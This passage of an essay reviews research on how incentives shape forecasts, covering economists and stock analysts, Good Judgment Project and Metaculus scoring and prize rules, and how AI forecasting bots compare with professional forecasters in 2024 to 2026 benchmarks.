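If clients take this forecast as honest, they can work out that her research pointed to 4%. But she thinks growth will probably be about 3%, so she expects her research to look a point too high. She would rather have clients believe it pointed to 3%. An honest economist with that result would forecast 2.5%, so she does too. In general, she squares the weight on her research, which here reduces it from a half to a quarter.

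Clients who understand this incentive will stop taking the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the forecasts then can't reveal everything the forecaster knows. In the simplest informative equilibrium, she says only "high" or "low", which clients in the example should interpret as 2.6% and 1.4%. These forecasts are correct on average, but an economist whose research points to 2.1% says "high", and so does one whose research points to 5%.

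In the competition model, the forecast closest to the actual figure wins, and the field is so large that many people hit the figure exactly and share the prize. Since everyone leans towards 2%, fewer people share it when growth turns out to be far from 2%. Moving slightly away from an honest 3% hardly reduces the economist's chance of being right, but it noticeably reduces the number of people she would have to share with. If everyone else were honest, she would do best to report 4%, ignoring the public information altogether. But when everyone exaggerates, the forecasts are more spread out and she has less reason to move. The equilibrium weight on her research is

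(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

or 0.62 in this case, which gives a forecast of 3.24%.

| What the economist does | Forecast | Average error (forecast minus actual) | Chance that the forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 3.00% | 0 | 50% |
| Shades it to look well informed | 2.50% | −0.50 | 24% |
| Competes for first place | 3.24% | +0.24 | 63% |

Researchers can't see what an economist privately believes, but they can measure her errors. If forecasts above the shared expectation usually prove too high, and those below it too low, forecasters are moving too far from it. If forecasts above it usually prove too low, and those below it too high, that suggests forecasters are shading their forecasts toward it.

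A concern for reputation can also lead economists to exaggerate. The shading result assumes that the economist knows no more about her own ability than her clients do. Better-informed economists rely less on the public information, so their forecasts vary more, and an economist who knows she is good may exaggerate to prove it. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that whether forecasters are cautious or exaggerate depends on whether they know how good they are.

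### Who strays from the consensus

Laster and colleagues used a simpler model, in which all forecasters know the same probabilities and publicity goes to whoever gets the figure right. Forecasters who cared only about accuracy would all forecast the mean, but if they cared only about publicity, their forecasts would spread out in proportion to the probabilities. For example, 5% of them would forecast an outcome with a 5% chance, even though none of them thought it the most likely. Frongillo and colleagues found the same pattern in very large contests on yes/no questions.

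The model predicts that forecasters who need publicity most will differ most from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of the following year's US growth from two decades of *Blue Chip* surveys. Economists at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. The average was 0.41 for banks, 0.52 for securities firms and 0.82 for independent forecasters, who have to attract their own clients. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

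Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, also found that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. The difference between employers therefore seems real, but publicity may not be the cause. Independents also had the largest errors in the *Blue Chip* data, so they may just have had fewer resources and less reliable methods.

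Laster and colleagues raise another possibility, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis. Journalists who want a range of opinions may keep calling the same reliably gloomy or cheerful economists, whether or not they are right. Such economists would stay on the same side of the consensus year after year, whereas a forecaster hoping to win a contest has no particular reason to do so.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used *Business Week* data on 118 economists from 1971 to 1992 to see whether individuals' forecasts changed over their careers. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), their growth forecasts moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience, and the more radical forecasts were less accurate. Those who stayed with one employer changed little, while 11 people who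 founded firms bearing their own names changed much more. Because it follows the same people over time, this is better evidence for the publicity motive than a comparison of different people, although someone who starts a firm may also lose colleagues and data, which could change their forecasts.

The effect of experience has not held up as well as the difference between employers. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, got results from the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey that contradict the earlier finding, and suggested that a difference in how the two surveys work might explain both. The Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so forecasters get no publicity from it. Still, anonymity may not make them honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Stark's analysis as evidence that the incentives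 are similar in anonymous surveys. Forecasters may submit the same figures they sell to clients.

### What boldness does to an analyst's career

Stock analysts forecast company earnings, and their careers provide more direct evidence of what employers reward. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect, and they also published later and revised more often.

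Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts with more experience or a better record were more likely to make bold forecasts. Both results fit Ottaviani and Sørensen's account, in which people become bolder as they learn how good they are. But they could also arise without any strategic motive, because experienced analysts may know more, and someone with better private information should depart from the consensus more often.

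Brokerage firms reward optimism as well as accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career prospects than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered a company whose shares their own firm had underwritten, their prospects depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. An analyst's distance from the consensus may therefore reflect a wish to please the firm's clients, a motive that forecasters in tournaments mostly lack.

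### Separating herding from shared information

People who read the same statistics will make similar forecasts even if they never see each other's, so similarity alone is not evidence of herding.

Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, used the stock market's reaction to analysts' recommendations to get around this problem. If analysts herd, a recommendation that moves towards the consensus gives investors little information, while one that moves away probably reflects something the analyst knows. The study covered 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005, according to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), and investors did react more to recommendations that moved away from the consensus. This is evidence that analysts herd when they recommend buying or selling. The result may not apply to numerical forecasts, which, unlike these recommendations, can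 be checked against a published figure.

Researchers usually test numerical forecasts by examining their errors. Laster and colleagues report one such test, in which Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) studied forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. Forecasts were too high by an extra 5.6 to 7.9 hundredths of a percentage point for every 10 hundredths they were above the previous month's consensus, so less than half of the typical departure was justified. In *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, Zitzewitz (2001) estimated that stock analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. Ottaviani and Sørensen's competition model would produce a similar factor if an analyst's private information were a sixth as precise as the public information.

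Such tests can easily overstate their evidence. If an unexpected recession makes 50 forecasts too high, a researcher has observed one surprise, not 50 independent mistakes. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) designed a test to withstand such shocks and information that analysts share. It averages how often forecasts above the consensus prove too high and how often forecasts below it prove too low. An unexpected fall in earnings raises the first rate and lowers the second, so its effects largely cancel out. An average above 50% suggests exaggeration, and one below 50% suggests herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe the results of this test and Zitzewitz's as strong evidence of exaggeration.

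Neither result shows that analysts exaggerate on purpose, because random mistakes produce similar patterns. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, modelled forecasters who ignore each other but whose forecasts contain individual mistakes. Suppose one of them mistakenly forecasts half a point too high in March. In April a new mistake is as likely to be low as high, so on average the forecast falls back towards the consensus. In a test based on revisions, this looks like herding. In a test based on errors, it looks like exaggeration, because the March forecast was too far from the consensus and wrong in that direction. If the mistakes vary as much as the honest differences between forecasters, people who report exactly what they believe will appear to exaggerate by a factor of two.

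Forecasters who update at different times can also appear to herd. Someone who hasn't looked at the data for three months will be far from the consensus and will move towards it when they catch up. After accounting for these possibilities, Clements found little evidence of herding or deliberate exaggeration in US forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013.

The same conflict between tests appears in newer data. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied monthly forecasts, up to 2024, for nine currencies against the dollar. Tests based on revisions indicated herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but gave a significant result in only 44% when they used an earlier one. Tests based on errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and most of the rest pointed to exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt attribute the differences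 between forecasters mainly to differing views and random error. Measures of economic uncertainty made little difference, although many people expect more herding when the future is unclear.

Even when forecasters make forecasts that are too extreme, they may sincerely believe them. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual economists overreact to their own news, while the consensus forecast underreacts to the group's news. They explain both findings without assuming that anyone answers strategically. Each economist makes too much of what they have learned but has learned only part of what the group knows.

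The best evidence here that professionals respond strategically to rank is probably Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*. The paper treats the annual "All-star" rankings, and the competition for rewards within each firm, as contests. Between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than the leaders to become bolder in the remaining months. The effect was stronger for standings measured closer to the end of the year. This fits the theory of trailing contestants, while constant overconfidence or constant random error would not explain why the same analysts changed their behaviour as their position changed.

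The evidence on whether analysts follow each other is less settled. Cohn and Juergens (2014) separated analysts' influence on each other's earnings forecasts from the effect of news that reaches everyone. They estimated that when one analyst publishes a forecast one cent above another's, the other raises theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. More reputable analysts had more influence, as expected if colleagues were learning from them. Cohn and Juergens found no support for herding or exaggeration driven by career concerns. But *Do financial analysts herd?* reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd. It relies on a model in which, as more analysts join, forecasts move closer together if analysts prefer to be near each other and further apart if they prefer to stand out. Its conclusion depends on how well this model describes analysts, whereas the tests of forecast errors measure directly whether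 analysts went too far.

### Reputation compared with points

An economist who shades her forecast responds to a different incentive from a tournament entrant who copies the displayed crowd forecast for points. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, she moves towards the public expectation even if she is the only forecaster. She wants clients to think her research was accurate, and they judge her by what the forecast reveals about it. If she simply repeats a consensus they can already read, they learn nothing about her ability. A tournament score doesn't depend on how the entrant arrived at a number, so a copied forecast earns as many points as an identical one based on weeks of research.

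Forecasters should therefore be more tempted to copy on a platform that adds up relative scores than in economics, where they need to give clients a reason to pay. This may be why studies of economists find so much standing out. Because the incentives differ, the weak evidence of herding in those studies doesn't show that herding is rare on platforms.

The remedies also differ, because a platform can hide the crowd's forecast for a while, but nobody can hide the public statistics that economists share. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the incentive to shade forecasts would disappear if clients committed in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. Tournaments already do this with a proper scoring rule, although a prize for first place brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

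Platforms can also detect herding more easily because they control what forecasters see. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly varied the information available to people forecasting company earnings. If the forecasts of people who can see others' forecasts end up closer together than those of people who can't, seeing those forecasts is the likely cause. Some of this convergence may be sensible learning, so researchers also need to check whether the forecasts become more accurate.

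## What Good Judgment and Metaculus found when they changed their rules

The Good Judgment Project avoided many of the problems of prize contests by paying its forecasters the same amount regardless of accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) reports that participants received $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second if they had answered at least 25 questions that year. (The project has also given the minimum as 30.) Accurate forecasters gained only status, through leaderboards of the best Brier scores in each experimental group and promotion to the elite teams.

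In the third year, the average participant attempted about 55 of 233 questions, so the project filled in missing scores on its leaderboards. If someone working alone had no forecast on a question on a given day, they received the average score of their experimental group. Team members received their team's average instead.

Scoring forecasters relative to their group made easy questions no more attractive than hard ones for people working alone, since they gained only by beating the group. It worked less well in teams. A member who expected a Brier score of 0.30 (lower is better) on a question where the team averaged 0.20 would get a better personal score by not answering. Weaker members of the strongest teams had the most reason not to answer.

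Because gaps were filled with an average score, forecasters could also gain by copying the mean forecast, which always scores better than the average forecaster when forecasters disagree. Most participants couldn't see enough of other people's forecasts to do this, but one randomly assigned group worked alone and could see how others' forecasts were distributed. Mellers and colleagues recognised the risk of "mindless 'herding'" in this group. Its members were more accurate than people who saw no one else's forecasts and less accurate than people in teams. That doesn't show whether they learned from the crowd or copied it, since copying a good average also improves a person's score. The project dropped the group after the first year because of poor accuracy, presumably compared with the teams.

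### Correcting for the choice of questions

For their research, Mellers and colleagues left out the filled-in scores and standardised the real ones by subtracting the question's average Brier score from each person's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Someone who scores 0.15 on a question where the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10 gets −0.5. So does someone who scores 0.50 on a harder question where the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.20.

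This is a reasonable way to compare people after the event, but it would work badly as a leaderboard score because dividing by the standard deviation makes the score improper. Suppose a large crowd's forecasts cluster around 80%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores will be about four times as large if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by it makes the scores count only a quarter as much when the event doesn't happen, so someone who believes 80% would do best to report 94%. The project's forecasters had no reason to do this, because the project had told them to minimise their ordinary Brier scores.

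Item response theory, the method from psychological testing that Schuler and colleagues recommended, makes a fuller correction. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, applied it to the project's data. Their model takes the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and converts it to a scale on which 50% is 0, 84% is about 1 and 98% is about 2. It then assumes that

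converted forecast = easiness of the question + weight × forecaster's skill + random error

The weight measures how well a question separates good forecasters from bad ones. Easiness changes as the resolution date approaches, so the model accounts for early forecasters having less information.

Suppose typical forecasters assign the correct answer a probability of 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, or 1.28 and −0.25 on the converted scale. Dana answers only easy questions and assigns the correct answer 90%. Eli answers only hard ones and assigns it 60%, which converts to 0.25. Dana's Brier score is 0.01 and Eli's is 0.16, so Dana looks much better. But under the model, if the weight is 1, Dana is average and Eli is 0.5 above average. This comparison requires other people to have answered both kinds of question, because only their forecasts show how much harder Eli's questions were.

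Merkle and colleagues tested how well ten forecasts could predict someone's results on 66 further questions. The correlation was 0.73 for the model's skill estimates, 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for ordinary ones. However, they compared each measure with itself, so the 0.73 shows how well the model's estimates predicted its own later estimates, not people's later Brier scores. They also used only 241 forecasters who had answered nearly all of 133 questions, so the test doesn't show how well the model corrects for missing answers.

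The skill estimate isn't proper either, as Merkle and colleagues acknowledge. On their scale, a wrong forecast lowers the estimate by as much as the same forecast would have raised it if right. If the weights are fixed, someone who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects a higher estimate the closer their forecast is to 100%. The forecaster the model rated best in the project's data did use extreme probabilities. Merkle and colleagues found this willingness to take risks appealing, but announcing the formula in advance would probably produce a lot more of it.

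In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built a version of the item response model around the Brier score, which the project had told people to minimise. Its skill estimates from the first three years predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than either earlier Brier scores or the estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model. This is a more convincing test because the outcome was not the model's own estimate.

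Both models treat unanswered questions as uninformative. This is wrong if good forecasters choose questions differently from bad ones, because their choices then contain information about skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) added those choices to the earlier model. It found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and that including the choices improved the skill estimates beyond what the forecasts alone could provide.

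The finding is about how many questions people chose, so it isn't evidence that good forecasters looked for easy ones. Bo and colleagues write that one can "safely assume" that people choose questions strategically, but only as an assumption to motivate their model. About 66% of the possible forecasts are missing from the full dataset they describe, which covers more than 4,300 forecasters, and some of those gaps must reflect lack of time or interest.

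Answering more questions doesn't necessarily make anyone a better forecaster, either. Superforecasters attempted 54% of the questions in the third year, compared with 24% for participants as a whole, but by then the project had told them they were exceptional and put them in elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, include the choice of questions among the behavioural signs of skill, but caution that such relationships are correlational. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could also give people an incentive to participate. It probably could, but if participation raised people's ratings, weak forecasters would answer more questions too, and the number of answers would be a weaker sign of skill.

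### Metaculus's early prizes and the copying bot

Metaculus has changed its rules more often than the Good Judgment Project did and has published its reasons. Until late 2023, its main ranking added up each forecaster's Metaculus points, which Metaculus describes as roughly a combination of a score against chance and a score against other forecasters, with extra weights that depended on how many people had answered. The points were proper on each question, but adding them up rewarded people for answering more questions. Someone who earned 5 points on each of 1,000 questions would outrank someone who earned 40 on each of 100.

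Tournaments with prize money used a different system from April 2021. It started from the relative score,

relative score = ln(f / m)

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and m is the probability the community median gave it. If the median was 40% and the forecaster said 80%, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. Metaculus averaged this over the question's lifetime, counting days without a forecast as zero, and added up the questions. It then calculated each entrant's "take":

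take = coverage × exp(sum of relative scores)

Each entrant's share of the prize pool was their take divided by everybody's takes combined. Because the exponential undoes the logarithm, each question multiplies the take by f/m. The forecaster who said 80% doubles their take. If they then give the next outcome half the probability the median gave it, their take halves, returning to what it was before the two questions.

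Metaculus (2022) describes the system as built on the "incentive-compatible Kelly betting rule". Kelly betting maximises the expected logarithm of a bankroll, which makes the bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. An entrant with that goal should report honestly, but one who wants the largest expected prize should exaggerate, as long as their share of the pool is small. Suppose an entrant thinks an event is 60% likely and the median forecast is 50%. An honest report multiplies their prize money by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.04. A report of 99% multiplies it by 1.98 or 0.02, for an average of about 1.20. Adding questions doesn't remove the incentive, because exaggerating has the same advantage on each one.

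Metaculus was more worried about copying. An entrant who always matched the median had a relative score of zero and a take equal to their coverage. Since most people did worse than the median, this was a good result. Metaculus calculated that a bot that copied the median on every question would have finished first in the Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the pool. If its owner had given copies to ten friends, the bots would almost certainly have won most of the money.

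In November 2021 Metaculus introduced hidden periods, during which forecasters can't see the community median, and made coverage in those tournaments count only the hidden period. Its worked example has three forecasters, one bot and a $1,000 pool. The bot wins $68 if coverage counts equally throughout, but nothing if only the hidden days count, because it then has no coverage.

A better bot would forecast 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median once it appeared. Metaculus estimated from two earlier tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put this bot in the bottom half of the rankings. The estimate assumes that the other forecasters would have entered the same probabilities without seeing the median. If they had been relying on it, hiding it would have lowered their scores too, and the bot would have ranked higher.

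By late 2023, Metaculus hid the median for only two or three days by default, although it noted that the period could last weeks in some tournaments. Three days is 3% of the time a 100-day question is open, far less than the 20% to 30% in the test. Metaculus accepts some copying because hiding the median for longer would also keep the forecast from the public.

### Ranking people by their average

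In late 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with the Baseline and Peer scores. For a yes/no question, where f is again the probability given to the actual outcome, the formulas are

Baseline score = 100 × log₂(2f)

Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

If three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their Baseline scores are 0, +49 and +85. Their Peer scores, which always add up to zero, are −46, +4 and +42.

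That was a large part of the appeal. Metaculus reports that most forecasters had negative relative scores, because the community prediction is very hard to beat, and that many found this demoralising and stayed out of tournaments. It thanks Sempere for first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score. The change also let Metaculus improve how it calculated the community prediction without changing anybody's score.

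For its Peer Accuracy leaderboard, Metaculus first tried ranking people by their plain average, and found that everyone at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it then required at least 30 questions, the people at the top had answered between 30 and 40. Moving the threshold up or down didn't help, because the leaders had always answered 1 to 20 questions more than the minimum.

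Chance alone could produce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 forecasters have no skill at all, and each Peer score has a standard deviation of 50. If they each answer four questions, the best average will typically be about +81. With 36 questions it will be about +27, and with 100 about +16. So the highest averages tend to belong to people who have answered as few questions as the rules allow. But selective answering would produce the same pattern if people reached the minimum with a good average and stopped to protect it, so we can't tell from the rankings which explanation is right.

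Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until each person had 40:

Peer Accuracy = sum of Peer scores / (number of questions answered, or 40 if that is larger)

Someone who averages +60 on five questions now scores 7.5 (a total of 300 divided by 40) and ranks below someone who averages +12 on 200 questions. Nobody is excluded for falling one question short of a minimum. Metaculus writes that the change "solves all the problems above".

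The final rule clearly stops people from leading with five lucky answers, but it is less clear whether it stops people just above the minimum from dominating. In the example with 1,000 unskilled forecasters, the best result after adding the zeros would be about +8 for people with four questions, +26 for people with 40 and +16 for people with 100. Luck now helps most at exactly 40 questions. Metaculus doesn't say how many questions the leaders had answered under the final rule, which would show whether people just above the minimum still dominated.

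The formula also changes a forecaster's incentives at 40 questions, because it works like a sum below that number and like an average above it. If someone with an average of +20 expects +10 on a new question, answering it should raise their score if it is their 30th question and lower it if it is their 50th.

Metaculus admits that "strategic users may be discouraged from participating in some questions" because the leaderboard uses an average. It suggested two possible remedies. People could declare, before their first forecast on a question, that it shouldn't count towards their average, or Metaculus could weight each question by how long the person had a forecast in place. If someone with 40 questions at +20 joins another halfway through and performs just as well from then on, they score +10 on that question. This lowers their plain average to 19.8, but their weighted average stays at 20.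 Weighting would therefore remove the penalty for joining late, but someone who expected to do worse than usual on a question would still have a reason to skip it.

Metaculus also considered awarding medals every three or six months, but luck had too much influence over such short periods. It limited medals to the top 5% of each leaderboard because some forecasters in the top 10% of past rankings seemed to have been lucky or to have made little effort.

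### Trying new prize formulas on old tournaments

Metaculus changed how it divides tournament prizes in March 2024. In Metaculus's announcement, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain wrote that a single user had won more than 90% of the pool in some past tournaments, and that this discouraged people who fell behind early. Under the new rule, each entrant's prize is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing.

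Sylvain gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 pool. One forecaster averages +40 per question and finishes with 1,200 points. Another is just as good but joins halfway through and finishes with 600. A third averages +10 and finishes with 300, and two others have negative totals. The pool is split in proportion to the squares of the positive totals, which are 1,440,000, 360,000 and 90,000, so the prizes are $762, $190 and $48.

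Sylvain's companion post, *New Tournament Scoring*, explains how Metaculus chose this formula. Dividing the money in proportion to the totals spread it too thinly, so Metaculus had to choose between squaring the totals and taking an exponential. An exponential of the sum would give nearly all the money to one person in a long tournament, so Metaculus tested exponentials of the average score multiplied by a fixed number of "equivalent questions". It recalculated the prizes in its past tournaments under each formula. The table shows the old rule, the two squaring formulas, and the exponentials that spread the money about as Metaculus wanted.

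| Prize formula | Share won by the best forecaster | Share won by the top ten | Prize left for someone who joins halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of summed Baseline scores | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of summed Peer scores | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of Baseline, 15 equivalent questions | 26% | 76% | 3% |
| Exponential of Peer, 30 equivalent questions | 31% | 65% | 3% |

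(By the formula that Sylvain uses elsewhere in the post, the last two figures for late joiners should be about 5%. They would still be much lower than under the squares.)

Squared Peer scores would have halved the winner's share of the prize money but increased the top ten's combined share. Forecasters in second to tenth place would have won 52% of the money instead of 20%, partly because everyone below them would have won less.

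The figure for late joiners follows from the formula, which squares points, so half the points earn a quarter of the prize. Metaculus wanted late joiners to lose the same share of their prize whether they were good or bad forecasters, and squaring achieves this. With an exponential formula, better forecasters would lose a larger share.

Metaculus also tested what happens when an organiser adds questions everyone can answer. Suppose a forecaster has 1,200 Baseline points and 600 Peer points after 30 questions, and the organiser adds five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?", on which everyone says 99.9%. Each new question adds 100 to the Baseline total and nothing to the Peer total. The forecaster's take roughly doubles under squared Baseline scores, from 1,440,000 to 2,890,000, but stays at 360,000 under squared Peer scores.

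Prizes depend on the ratios between people's takes, so one person's take is a slightly misleading measure here. If a rival has 600 Baseline points, the five easy questions raise the rival's take too, and the ratio between the two takes falls from 4 to 2.4. Easy questions would therefore move money from better forecasters to worse ones. Squared Peer scores still do better on this test, because under them the easy questions leave every ratio unchanged.

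These calculations are reliable evidence about the formulas. If Metaculus applies a ranking rule to its records and finds people with four answers at the top, it doesn't need a control group to show that the rule ranks those records badly. The same is true of the 41% and 21% figures. But calling 41% "too concentrated" and 21% "balanced" is a matter of preference, and Metaculus presents it that way.

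The records are much weaker evidence about how people will respond to the new rule. Forecasters in the old tournaments competed under the old rule, and if it led some of them to exaggerate, their scores were more spread out than honest scores would have been. The recalculated prizes could then be too concentrated. People might also answer more questions under the new rule, since answering half of them now earns a quarter of the prize instead of 39%.

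Comparing tournaments before and after March 2024 wouldn't settle this either, because the questions and the participants changed at the same time. Only randomly assigning the prize rules could do that. The Good Judgment Project used random assignment to show that training and working in teams both improved accuracy. But it paid everyone on the same terms, so its experiments don't show what a different payment rule would have done.

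### How squaring the total rewards risk

Sylvain's announcement tells forecasters that, to maximise their total score, they should "always predict your honest belief". That is correct, but the prize depends on the square of the total. For any uncertain quantity S,

expected value of S² = (expected value of S)² + variance of S

An entrant who wants the largest expected prize therefore benefits from variance as well as from a high expected score. Extremizing lowers the expected score slightly but raises the variance a lot. The cut-off at zero adds to the incentive to extremize, because a total far below zero is treated the same as one just below it.

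The incentive weakens as the number of questions, N, grows. If the questions are independent and alike, the expected total grows in proportion to N, so its square grows in proportion to N², while the variance grows only in proportion to N. Metaculus relies on this when it calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

The number of questions needed depends on how much better the forecaster is than the crowd. Suppose everyone else says 50% on every question, and there are so many entrants that one person's result barely changes the sum of all the takes. An entrant who gives the same report on every question would do best as follows.

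| Entrant's belief | Number of questions | Best report | Gain in expected prize over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | about 72% | 84% |
| 60% | 100 | about 65% | 22% |
| 60% | 1,000 | about 60.5% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 30 | about 84% | 4% |
| 80% | 100 | about 81% | 0.4% |

"Essentially proper" is a fair description for someone who knows far more than the crowd, even at 100 questions, but not for someone with only a small advantage. Luck makes up most of the variation in that person's total score, and they gain from having more of it. Most entrants are closer to having a small advantage, since few people consistently beat a crowd by 30 percentage points.

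Incentives also change during a tournament. Suppose one question remains, the crowd says 50% and an entrant believes 60%. If the entrant has 1,200 points, their best report is about 61%. If they have only 100 points, it is 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus allows, because being wrong can cost them only the small prize that 100 points would earn. Unlike a prize for first place, the squared prize gives leaders no reason to hedge.

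Squaring also makes it profitable to combine accounts. If two equally good forecasters each answer half the questions and finish with 600 points, each has a take of 360,000, for a total of 720,000. If they shared one account, they would finish with 1,200 points and a take of 1,440,000, twice that total.

Dropping coverage from the formula also made the hidden period a weaker deterrent to copying. Under the earlier rule, someone who waited for the median to appear could lose their whole prize. Now they score zero for the hidden days and can copy for the rest. If the median is hidden for three days of a 100-day question, a copier misses only 3% of it. Copying also scores better per question than before, because the community prediction usually has a positive Peer score, while its relative score was zero by definition. Squaring the scores limits the benefit of copying, since a copier who averages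 +5 gets only a sixteenth as much prize money as a forecaster who averages +20.

Metaculus has a stricter remedy for copying. Its rules as of August 2026 include a "spot" score, which normally counts only the forecast in place when the community prediction appears, so anyone who waits to copy that prediction has no forecast to score. Metaculus proposed a similar idea in late 2023 for people who want to make one careful forecast without having to keep updating it. But spot scores don't reward forecasters for reacting to later news, so a platform that wants current forecasts can't rely on them alone.

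The same rules let organisers give a question less weight if it is closely correlated with others in the tournament. Correlation matters for the squared prize because it increases the variance of scores. If 30 questions form three groups of ten, and the questions in each group all resolve the same way, an entrant who gives the same forecast for every question in a group faces ten times the variance in total score that 30 independent questions would produce. The tournament then rewards risk as much as one with only three questions would. Giving each question a tenth of its normal weight prevents a group from counting ten times, but the tournament still has, in effect, only three independent questions.

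One Metaculus rule change, made to save administrative costs, gives some forecasters more reason to gamble. In tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, the minimum prize is $50, up from $10, and money that would have gone to smaller prizes goes to people with higher scores. In Sylvain's example, the third forecaster would lose the $48, and the other two would receive $800 and $200. Someone who expects to finish just below the new minimum has a good reason to gamble near the end, because an honest forecast is likely to earn them nothing.

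## AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus also runs a tournament series for AI systems called FutureEval, which began in 2024 as AI Benchmarking. A typical bot searches the news, prompts a large language model several times for a probability and submits a combination of the answers. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, 297 scored questions and a $50,000 prize pool. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records on the site, separately answered 99 of the questions.

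To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a bot into the team. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the actual outcome. The last column of the table translates each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

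| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 | 49.9% |

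The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), except for the interval, which is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be luck. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, so it is weak evidence of further improvement since spring.

Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot on the shared questions. In summer only four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

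The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock. When Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters clearly beat the best AI system. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is stronger evidence of a real difference, though still not statistically significant.

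The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The institute planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026, but these had apparently not changed the conclusion by late November. After talking to the institute's staff, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and he still cited the July announcement. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election.

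Bots also enter some of Metaculus's ordinary tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in its Summer Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots, but is cautious about the result and compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

### Bots that answered only some of the questions

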